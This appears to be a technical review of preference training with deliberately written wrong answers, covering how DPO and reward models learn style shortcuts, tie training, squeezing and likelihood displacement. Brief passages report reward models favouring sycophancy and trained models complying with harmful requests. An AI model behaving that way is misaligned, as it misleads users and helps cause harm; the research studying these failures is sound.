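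The test had 350 problems, so these percentages correspond to 40 flagged errors out of 59 before training and 21 out of 47 afterwards. The number of unflagged errors rose from 19 to 26, so the drop in the share flagged can't be fully explained by training removing the obvious errors and leaving the subtle ones. With such small numbers, chance could account for some of the change, and the gain in accuracy was only 12 problems. Nikazad and Ramanujan suspect that preference training made the model more confident in whatever it writes.

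### When there are no natural mistakes to collect

All of these methods need a model that fails often enough. If a model gets a problem wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is about 5 percent in five attempts and 28 percent in 32. Gemma's outbursts were common enough that a few hundred conversations could supply the 280 rejected replies. Rarer harms are impractical to collect this way. If a model gave dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, collecting 280 examples would take about 280 million conversations, and someone would have to find the bad replies among them.

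A developer can often make failures more common without asking for them. In the longest tests of Gemma, the average frustration score rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth, so the researchers could produce the behaviour by continuing to reject its answers. BugPilot gets its bugs by giving agents a demanding task. *Self-Taught Evaluators* uses a related method, in which the model answers an altered question as well as it can. A maths model that solves nearly every problem in one collection will make natural mistakes on a harder collection, although these may differ from its rare mistakes on the easy problems.

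Developers who use natural mistakes must also be able to recognise them. Setlur and colleagues had final answers to check against, and Self-Contrast had a good answer to every prompt. When a long medical explanation has no reference answer, a sampled reply may contain an error that neither the developer nor an LLM judge can detect. If the developer instructs the model to include a specific false claim, and the model complies, the developer knows what the error is and where it appears. An instructed wrong answer may be the only rejected answer available for such questions, and for harms too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

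## Does the training teach a model to recognise errors, or the style of wrong answers?

Preference training can teach a model to recognise either errors or the style of wrong answers, because learning any feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones lowers the loss. Good evidence shows that models learn style when style predicts the label. Most of that evidence comes from pairs that don't include wrong answers written on instruction, so applying it to pairs that do is partly an inference.

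### How a shortcut lowers the loss

Suppose a model has written the rejected answers for 100 preference pairs on instruction, and the chosen answer happens to be longer in 90 of them, as may have happened with SeaPO's hallucinated answers. Now imagine a reward model that can measure length and nothing else. It gives the longer answer a lead of $w$ points, and training adjusts $w$ to minimise the average loss:

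$$\mathcal{L}(w) = 0.9\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{w}).$$

The loss falls from 0.69 at $w = 0$ to its minimum of 0.33 at $w = \log 9$, about 2.2. The reward model then ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, although it has no access to what the answers mean. On 100 natural errors, each paired with a correct answer of the same length, its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as chance. If the wrong answers were all longer than the correct ones, its accuracy would be zero.

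A language model could learn from both the content and the length of answers, but relying on length weakens the training signal for everything else. Each pair affects the model's parameters in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. This weight starts at 0.5. Once length gives the longer answer a lead of 2.2 points, the weight falls to 0.1, a fifth of its original value, for the 90 of 100 pairs in which the longer answer is correct. For the ten pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, it rises to 0.9, so the model can still learn from them that length is unreliable.

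Ordinary preference data contain much weaker shortcuts. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63 percent of pairs across open datasets. At 60 percent, the best rule based on length alone lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.67, yet reward models trained on such data come to favor length strongly. Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, but *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* also lists an agreeable tone and sycophancy.

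Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help, as Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove for a simplified model. They describe each answer by a list of traits, some of which determine its quality, and let the model's score be a weighted sum of them. Let $\mu$ hold the average difference in each trait between chosen and rejected answers, and let $\Sigma$ hold the average products of those differences. As long as the leads stay small, DPO ends with weights that satisfy

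$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model. Take just two traits, accuracy and length, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1, and let $r$ be the average product of the two differences. The weight on length is then

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{length}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{length}} - r\,\mu_{\text{accuracy}}}{1-r^2}.$$

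The weight on length is zero only if the two terms in the numerator cancel. With average differences of 0.6 in accuracy and 0.5 in length, and $r = 0.3$, length gets about 70 percent as much weight as accuracy, even if every label is correct. Adding pairs from the same source doesn't remove this weight, because it only makes the estimates of the same averages more precise. The proof covers only this simplified model, but the researchers report the same pattern in neural networks and language models.

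### Pairs that were too easy to tell apart

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues found a case in which easily separated pairs seem to have taught the wrong lesson. They used DPO to train six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on pairs from seven sources. All seven used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. In one source, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model in training wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged how often it complied fully:

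| Model | GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | Human-labelled pairs | Own answers, ranked by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 41% | 29% |

On the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. By the formula above, a single trait that identified the chosen answer in 99 percent of pairs could bring the loss down to 0.06. On the self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, a very simple model, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped in the self-generated pairs. The researchers conclude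 that the models had learned superficial differences between the two sources of the answers instead of what makes an answer safe.

The safest models were trained on pairs whose two answers the classifier could distinguish moderately well. When it could barely distinguish them, attacks succeeded more often, possibly because the labels were inconsistent or the answers differed little in safety.

The researchers did not find which superficial trait the model used as a shortcut to tell the two sides of each pair apart. After training on pairs that combined human-chosen answers with the model's own, 51 percent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 49 percent when the researchers matched the average length of the two sides, 60 percent when they removed stray formatting, and 53 percent when they matched relevance to the prompt. The two sides of a dataset can therefore still be easy to tell apart after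 a developer filters out the obvious traits.

DPO may also have trained models away from refusing in their own words, because GPT-4o's answer was always the chosen one, even if the model's own answer was a safe refusal. Having a reward model pick the best and worst answers from a pool written by 11 models should remove most such cases, and it lowered the success rate of attacks to between 4 and 39 percent. For every model, the rate was still higher than with self-generated pairs, so mislabelled refusals probably don't explain the whole difference.

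None of the seven sources contained instructed wrong answers. If one model writes both answers in a pair, a classifier can't tell them apart by author, though the instruction to answer badly might leave its own trace. *More is Less* shows how training can fail when such a trace is strong, but it doesn't show whether instructed wrong answers have one. The effect of authorship may be small in ordinary reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that sensitivity to the style of particular models accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16 percent in individual reward models.

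### What extra text in a prompt changes

Research on maths training offers a hint of how large the trace of an instruction could be. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, studied self-distillation, in which the same model acts as student and teacher. The student answers a problem from the bare prompt. The teacher has a correct solution $h$ in its prompt, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. For each token $y_t$ in the student's answer, the training signal is

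$$e_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid x, h, y_{<t}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

One would expect a correct solution to change mainly the numbers and symbols. Instead, the average size of $e_t$ was 0.263 on style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, and only 0.083 on numerals, operators and mathematical symbols. The model wrote more briefly and assertively when it had the solution, and students trained on this signal began to write shorter answers. (These are averages per token, so the share of the total effect that falls on style also depends on how many tokens of each kind there are.)

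An instruction to answer wrongly, like a correct solution given to the model, is extra text that the training record leaves out, and it may change the model's style just as much. But a model can ignore a solution it didn't need, whereas it must change the content of its answer to follow an instruction to be wrong.

### Benchmarks that set style against substance

To test whether a reward model learns shortcuts, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 percent of the chosen answers in a large dataset and trained an ordinary reward model on it. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the same phrase to a random share of them, and let the reward model pick the best. A reward model that had not learned the shortcut would pick answers with the phrase about as often as they occur, but this one picked them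 more often.

Even a rare shortcut matters when a reward model picks the best of many answers. If 10 percent of answers contain the phrase, a set of 8 includes at least one of them 57 percent of the time, and a set of 64 almost always does. A reward model that strongly favours the phrase would therefore nearly always pick an answer containing it from a set of 64.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses naturally occurring styles instead of an artificial planted phrase. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and GPT-4o rewrote both so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones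 the wrong answer has the richer style.

An example from the paper shows both weaknesses the benchmark measures. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, scored 46.6 percent on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. In 2026, *Patterning in Practice* found the same weakness in a reward model that its researchers had trained from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, on a standard preference dataset. They also retrained the model after reweighting each training pair based on its estimated effect on the loss for each type of comparison.

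| Comparison | Following style alone | Gemma 2 reward model | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 50% | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 0% | 42.4% | 56.6% |

A reward model that responded only to substance would score the same in all three rows. Reweighting cut the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons from 45 points to 17, so it removed much of the reliance on style. But accuracy at matched style did not improve, so the model had not become better at recognising errors. A variant with more detailed targets lost less accuracy on the easy comparisons and reached 52.6 percent on the hard ones, again with almost no change at matched style.

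RM-Bench contains both injected and natural errors. For its wrong chat answers, researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people then checked those errors. Its wrong maths and code answers are sampled mistakes. A difference in scores between these parts could therefore come from the type of error or from the subject. Newer tests cover more traits. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses JudgeBiasBench, which varies seven surface traits, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy, and Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Assertiveness is especially relevant to instructed wrong answers because some data-writing prompts forbid hedging.

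### How to test a particular dataset

A developer can start by training a small classifier on the answers without their questions, then testing how often it identifies the rejected answer in pairs it has not seen. Accuracy near 50 percent means that the answers alone reveal little about which one was rejected. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because some falsehoods are recognisable without the question. For example, anyone who knows the composition of air can reject "Oxygen, at about 78 percent of dry air."

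It therefore helps to train a second classifier only on crude measurements. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and measures the overlap in wording between texts. If these alone identify 90 percent of the rejected answers, the dataset has a shortcut. Otherwise, it may still have a shortcut that these measurements don't cover.

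Classifiers show which shortcuts are available, but to find out whether the trained model uses them, the developer has to test the model itself. This also works after DPO, with $\beta\log\rho$ as the score of an answer. One test keeps only pairs whose answers match in length and tone. Another swaps the styles, as RM-Bench does, so that the correct answer reads like an instructed wrong answer and the wrong one reads like a normal reply. The last test uses mistakes that the model made without being told to, since training on injected errors can fail to transfer to natural ones even when the two look alike. The table gives the expected results for three models that have learned different things.

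| Test pairs | Learned only style | Learned to spot only invented errors | Learned to spot errors in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same dataset | High | High | High |
| Length and tone matched | About 50% | High | High |
| Styles swapped | Below 50% | High | High |
| Sampled mistakes, style matched | About 50% | Not much above 50% | High |

The first row is the easiest to measure but can't distinguish the three models. Real models will fall somewhere between the columns. The swapped pairs also need a check that the rewriting didn't change any facts, because a rewrite that corrects an error would invalidate the test.

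Pairs of equally good answers in different styles provide a further measurement. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the squared lead $m_n$ that a model gives one answer over the other across $N$ such pairs:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2.$$

A model that ignores style scores zero. The length-only reward model from the first example would score about 4.8 on pairs of unequal length. Getting better at finding errors can raise a model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but it can't raise this score.

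### Matching the prompts

RLCD requires its two prompts to look as similar as possible, to keep style differences out of the answers. Pan and colleagues took this idea further to reduce the effect of style on their training signal. They gave the teacher a correct solution in one run and a wrong one in another, using the same template, which presented even the wrong solution as correct. Subtracting one signal from the other partly cancels the effect that any reference solution, right or wrong, has on the model's style.

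With Qwen3-4B, using both solutions instead of only the correct one raised average accuracy from 74.8 to 78.4 percent in maths and from 61.5 to 68.2 percent on logic puzzles. Adding the contrast to two older methods gave smaller gains, of 1.0 and 1.4 points in maths and 0.9 and 0.1 points in logic. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) shows algebraically that the subtraction cancels only the effects that are the same in both runs.

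The wrong solutions in these experiments were the student's own failed attempts, and the contrast adjusted a reinforcement learning signal instead of producing preference pairs. A developer could still use the template to write such pairs. The model would answer once with a correct reference and once with a wrong one, and the prompt would present both as correct. The wrong answer might then sound like a normal reply, because the model was not asked for a bad one. This would need testing, especially because a capable model may correct the error.

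### Making smaller edits

Error injection with small edits, such as RISE's changes of ten tokens in a step, hardly changes length, tone or formatting, so a model has few ways to lower the loss other than by responding to the changed content. Such pairs might be worth training on, since an existing reward model barely distinguished the two sentences in the Schrödinger example and so had something to learn from them.

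*More is Less* found that moderately separable pairs gave the safest models, but this isn't strong evidence against small edits. Its hard-to-separate pairs may also have had unclear labels, whereas two versions of an edited step can look nearly the same even when one is plainly wrong. The evidence for small edits is still indirect, though. RISE reduced the kinds of slips that it injected, which a model could hardly achieve by learning a style rule, but its experiments did not swap styles or measure whether the model recognised its own mistakes.

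### Mixing in answers to other questions

RRM (robust reward model) adds training pairs to break the link between style and label. It takes answers to other questions in the dataset and labels them as rejected answers to the current question. For a question about the atmosphere, a well-formatted answer about cooking rice would lose to a plain answer about nitrogen. If the rice answer was preferred for its own question, its style now appears in both preferred and rejected answers. When both answers in a pair come from other questions, RRM labels the pair a tie.

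The method can create 14 extra pairs from each original one. Liu and colleagues ran their first reward model on a random half of these and kept the pairs for which its predicted probability of a win was at least 0.2 away from the correct value (1 for the better answer, 0.5 for a tie). The kept pairs therefore include some that it ranked correctly but without much confidence. Adding them enlarged the dataset from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. The results on RewardBench were mixed:

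| Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With extra pairs | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The new reward model was also less biased towards the planted phrase. Using it instead of the old one to label pairs for DPO shortened replies from 2,416 to 1,723 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. The ties contributed little. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7 percent and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher.

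These pairs teach a reward model to check that an answer fits the question. They can't teach it that air isn't 78 percent oxygen, because the rejected answer in the new pairs is about something else. This may partly explain why the reasoning score fell, although the researchers suggest only that style matters less in maths and code.

Another problem with using RRM on instructed wrong answers is that it also marks an originally rejected answer as preferred over an off-topic one. This assumes that a model wrote the rejected answer as an acceptable reply. The assumption is false for the oxygen answer, so RRM would create pairs in which a deliberate falsehood is the chosen answer. A developer could leave those pairs out, but would then lose the ones that most directly reverse the link between style and label.

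### Marking equally good answers as ties

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in style. The developer labels one of the two as chosen at random. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero, so training pushes the model towards indifference. In the length example, adding 100 ties of unequal length to the 100 original pairs moves the best value of $w$ from 2.2 to 0.85. A model that could also read would then have more reason to use the content. The same reasoning holds for any trait that differs between tied answers, including traits that nobody has measured, which is an advantage over filtering by length. The researchers prove that, under their simplifying assumptions,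 ties reduce the weight on style without weakening what the model learns about quality.

Some ties are much more useful than others, because a tie corrects nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, then picks the ties whose two answers the model scores most differently. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. The model picked the better hotel 74.6 percent of the time with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1 percent of the time with 500 selected ones. In a second experiment, the safe answer to a request usually contained more emojis in training and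 fewer in the test. Accuracy was 59.3 percent with random ties and 68.4 percent with selected ones.

The researchers had built these shortcuts themselves, so they could produce ties by swapping the seven details or deleting the emojis. For instructed wrong answers, a developer could have a model rewrite a correct answer in the style of the wrong ones without changing the facts. Both versions would be correct, so the pair would be a tie, and they would differ only in the style that the instruction might have introduced.

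Somebody still has to judge that the two answers are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an online post about the method, one of the researchers agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. If a rewrite introduces a subtle error and the judge misses it, the judge labels a right answer and a wrong one as a tie, and training pushes the model to be indifferent between them.

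## What does preference training do with a rejected answer the model would hardly ever give?

A wrong answer written on instruction can match the chosen answer in length and tone and still be one the model would almost never give without the instruction. At the start of training, DPO gives such an answer the same weight as a mistake the model makes often. Lowering its probability further changes almost nothing that a user would see, so any benefit has to come from the update's effect on the model's other answers, and that effect can also be harmful.

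### Why every pair starts with the same weight

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = \beta\log\rho(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho(x,y_l)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Because the reference model is frozen, only the current model's probabilities inside $m$ can change. This gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

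Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. Because $m$ starts at zero, every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether the model would give the rejected answer half the time or once in a million tries.

The weight shrinks as $m$ grows, but $m$ depends only on ratios of probabilities. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a rejected lie, and training makes the lie a billion times less likely without changing the probability of the chosen answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.12 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.11. Training has then removed most of the loss on the pair, but no user would notice a difference because the lie was already so rare.

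### Three answers to one question

A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. To lower the log-probability of token $k$, gradient descent changes the scores in proportion to

$$\Delta z_i \propto \pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i=k],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for the others. The term $\pi_i$ comes from the normalising sum in the denominator.

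For illustration, take a weak model that names the capital of Australia as Sydney with probability 0.70, Canberra (the correct answer) with probability 0.29 and Perth with probability 0.01. Sydney is the mistake it really makes. Perth is what it might write when told to be wrong. Treating each name as one token, these are the effects of a single update of size 1:

| Update | Change in the three scores | Sydney | Canberra | Perth |
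|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Push Perth down | +0.70, +0.29, −0.99 | 78% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Push Sydney down | −0.30, +0.29, +0.01 | 57% | 42% | 1.1% |
| Push Canberra up | −0.70, +0.71, −0.01 | 37% | 62% | 1.0% |
| Prefer Canberra to Perth | 0, +1, −1 | 47% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Prefer Canberra to Sydney | −1, +1, 0 | 24% | 75% | 0.9% |

Penalising only Perth raises Sydney's score most, because Sydney was already the most likely answer. The score for Canberra, the correct answer, also rises, but by less, so its probability falls. Perth's probability drops by less than one percentage point while Sydney's rises by eight, nearly all of it from Canberra. Penalising Sydney instead helps Canberra most.

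DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. As long as the two answers compete at the same point in the text, the normalising terms cancel:

$$\big(\mathbb{1}[i=w]-\pi_i\big) - \big(\mathbb{1}[i=l]-\pi_i\big) = \mathbb{1}[i=w]-\mathbb{1}[i=l].$$

Preferring Canberra to Perth therefore doesn't change Sydney's score, and Canberra reaches only 53 percent. It reaches 62 percent with no rejected answer and 75 percent when the rejected answer is Sydney. A real network can't set each score separately, so these numbers illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

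By itself, the penalty on Perth could at most stop the model from giving that answer. If the other two answers split Perth's 1 percent in proportion to their own probabilities, the model's error rate would fall from 71 to 70.7 percent.

Rare errors have less effect under some other objectives. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that lowering an error's probability, instead of its log-probability, multiplies every score change by that probability. The change to Perth's score would then be a hundred times smaller. Reinforcement learning with a reward model also limits the effect, because it scores answers that the language model samples, and the model would rarely sample Perth. Developers can still train the reward model on instructed wrong answers, but it then has to generalise from them to the answers the language model actually gives.

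### What changes once the answers diverge

In the atmosphere pair, "Nitrogen" and "Oxygen" compete as the first word. From the second word on, the chosen answer continues a text that begins with "Nitrogen" and the rejected answer one that begins with "Oxygen". Training now changes two separate sets of scores:

$$\Delta z_i^{(w)} \propto \mathbb{1}[i=w]-\pi_i(\text{chosen context}), \qquad \Delta z_i^{(l)} \propto \pi_i(\text{rejected context})-\mathbb{1}[i=l].$$

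The normalising terms belong to different contexts and no longer cancel, so each penalty on a rejected token works like the penalty on Perth alone. Many of these penalties also have little direct use. For example, once a text begins with "Oxygen", the words "at about" may be quite likely, but penalising them changes only how the model would continue a lie it hardly ever starts.

The penalties can still affect ordinary answers because all contexts share the same parameters. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes this effect by multiplying each score change by a matrix that measures how strongly an update in one context influences predictions in another. Any useful generalisation from an instructed lie would have to come from this influence. Penalising a false claim about oxygen might make other false claims rarer, or it might only make sentences about oxygen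 rarer, including true ones.

The researchers found some generalisation. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models, of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from public preference datasets and tracked the probabilities of other texts during training. Reworded versions of the rejected answers lost probability faster than reworded versions of the chosen ones, although the models had trained on neither. This shows the effect carrying over between wordings of the same answer, but the effect of an instructed wrong answer must carry over from a falsehood the model wouldn't state to a different mistake that it would make. The experiment didn't test this, and its pairs were not instructed wrong answers.

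### Where the lost probability goes

In the same experiment, nearly every answer that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely during DPO, including the chosen one. They found that the lost probability had moved to the model's most likely next tokens. To measure this, they took the model's most likely token at each point in the chosen answer and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. When the model was instead trained to imitate the chosen answers, their log-probability rose from about −130 to −90.

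Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, penalising one label always raises the probability of the most likely remaining label. Unlikely labels generally lose probability, as Canberra did. The effect is stronger when the penalised label is already improbable and when the model gives its top label a high probability. Both conditions often hold when the rejected answer is a falsehood that a capable model wrote on instruction. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images, where squeezing arises from "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

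If the model already answers "nitrogen" 99 percent of the time, squeezing only makes that correct answer more likely. Squeezing is most dangerous when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and those are the answers a developer most wants to fix.

Razin and colleagues studied a related problem they named likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

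In the researchers' explanation, each token's score is the inner product of the token's vector, $W_i$, and a vector $h$ that represents the context. Training the model to prefer token $w$ to token $l$ moves $h$ along $W_w - W_l$, which changes every token's score in proportion to $\langle W_i, W_w-W_l\rangle$. Suppose the vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 4) for "Yes", and the first number represents negative meaning. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negative meaning and leaves (0, 2). Moving $h$ by this difference raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 8. This could explain why "Yes" gained in the researchers' experiment with "No" and "Never".

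For longer answers, they measure similarity with

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the context vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, subsets of pairs with higher scores lost more probability from their chosen answers, and in subsets with low scores the chosen answers gained. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected answer, so length matters here as well as in reward models.

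The refusal experiment shows that training on similar pairs can harm a model. The researchers sampled two replies to each unsafe request from the model itself, and for more than 70 percent of the requests both replies were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered Gemma-2B's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. When they instead used human-labelled replies from various other models, the chosen replies became more probable and the refusal rate didn't drop sharply. So rejected answers from another source don't always cause displacement, though the comparison also changed the chosen replies.

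None of these pairs contained instructed wrong answers, but the two mechanisms suggest that different methods carry different risks. A crude lie differs clearly from the chosen answer, which protects against the problem Razin and colleagues found, but its low probability makes squeezing worse. An injected error in a near-copy leaves most of the text similar to the chosen answer, and the altered token may also be very improbable. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply cause a significant part of displacement.

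### Limiting the penalty

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the DPO loss itself, which training can bring close to zero just by penalizing the rejected answer. To make the pattern visible, they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback, far longer than usual. Both the preferred and the rejected answers lost probability, the rejected ones faster, so texts outside the data gained it.

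Their alternative, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's current probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the original probability. When $\beta$ is 0.1, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore adds only $\beta\log 2$, or 0.07, to $m$. Under ordinary DPO, making that answer a billion times less likely adds 2.07. To lower the bounded loss much further, the model has to make the chosen answer more likely. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, bounded DPO scored 27.2 to DPO's 25.3 with the small Qwen model, and 74.3 to 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single run on ordinary preference data.

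Adding a likelihood term for the chosen answer, as RISE does with a small weight, also counteracts displacement. Cho and colleagues warn that at common settings this term has at least ten times the weight of the DPO part, so the model may drift far from the reference model.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the penalty on the rejected answer only when that answer is already extremely unlikely. An instructed lie could be that unlikely from the first training step, and most of the remaining signal would then come from the chosen answer. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also penalises the reference model's most likely reply, generated by picking the top token at each step, to target what the model would actually say. But this extra penalty applies only while the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. If the rejected answer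 is a lie the model would hardly ever tell, the extra penalty would usually not apply, even if the model's own most likely reply were wrong.

Ren and Sutherland made the rejected answers more likely before penalising them. They first trained the model to imitate both answers in each pair and then ran DPO. Before DPO, this model did slightly worse than one that had imitated only the chosen answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. They justify the method by noting that both answers in ordinary pairs are often reasonable. But if the rejected answer is a falsehood written on instruction, their method would first teach the model to state that falsehood.

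### Mistakes that the model prefers

DPO's reliance on ratios also weakens training in the opposite case, where the model finds the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured how often this happens in UltraFeedback. Even for a reference model that had already been through preference training, it was true of about 45 percent of pairs. (Length may account for some of this, since a longer text has a lower total probability.)

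Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, written $\Delta_\theta$ for the model being trained and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. DPO weights the pair by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$, which depends on how much $\Delta$ has improved over the reference model, not on whether the chosen answer is now the more likely one. The researchers' method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. Some other methods drop the reference model from the loss. The table shows the weights under each approach when $\beta$ is 1. The middle row is the researchers' own example of a pair that is still in the wrong order, and the last row adds a lie that the model is very unlikely to give.

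| Pair | $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ | $\Delta_\theta$ | DPO | HyPO | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the wrong answer, before training | −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same pair, partly corrected | −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Instructed lie, before training | 12 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000006 |

At the start of training, DPO gives the same weight to a mistake the model would really make and to a wrong answer it wrote on instruction and would hardly ever give otherwise. DPO then reduces the weight on the real mistake before the model has corrected it. HyPO fixes this, but gives the instructed answer as much weight as DPO does. Only the loss without a reference model gives the instructed answer almost no weight, but training with it is less stable.

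On Llama-3-8B, HyPO ranked 60.4 percent of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9 percent for DPO, and its answers beat DPO's in 56 percent of comparisons. The paper's larger gains also depend on a stronger reference model and an extra margin. The experiments used ordinary preference data, and HyPO assumes that the labels are mostly right. That assumption is risky for wrong answers written on instruction, because a model told to be wrong may accidentally write a correct answer. The model may well give that answer a higher probability than the chosen one, and HyPO would then train especially hard against it.

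### Why the chosen answer matters more

If a model learns so little directly from many rejected answers, most of DPO's benefit should come from the chosen ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model ranked five existing or newly sampled answers to each prompt, and the researchers varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. None of the answers was deliberately wrong. The scores below are for UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies with those of a strong reference model, and the scores here are corrected for length.

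| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

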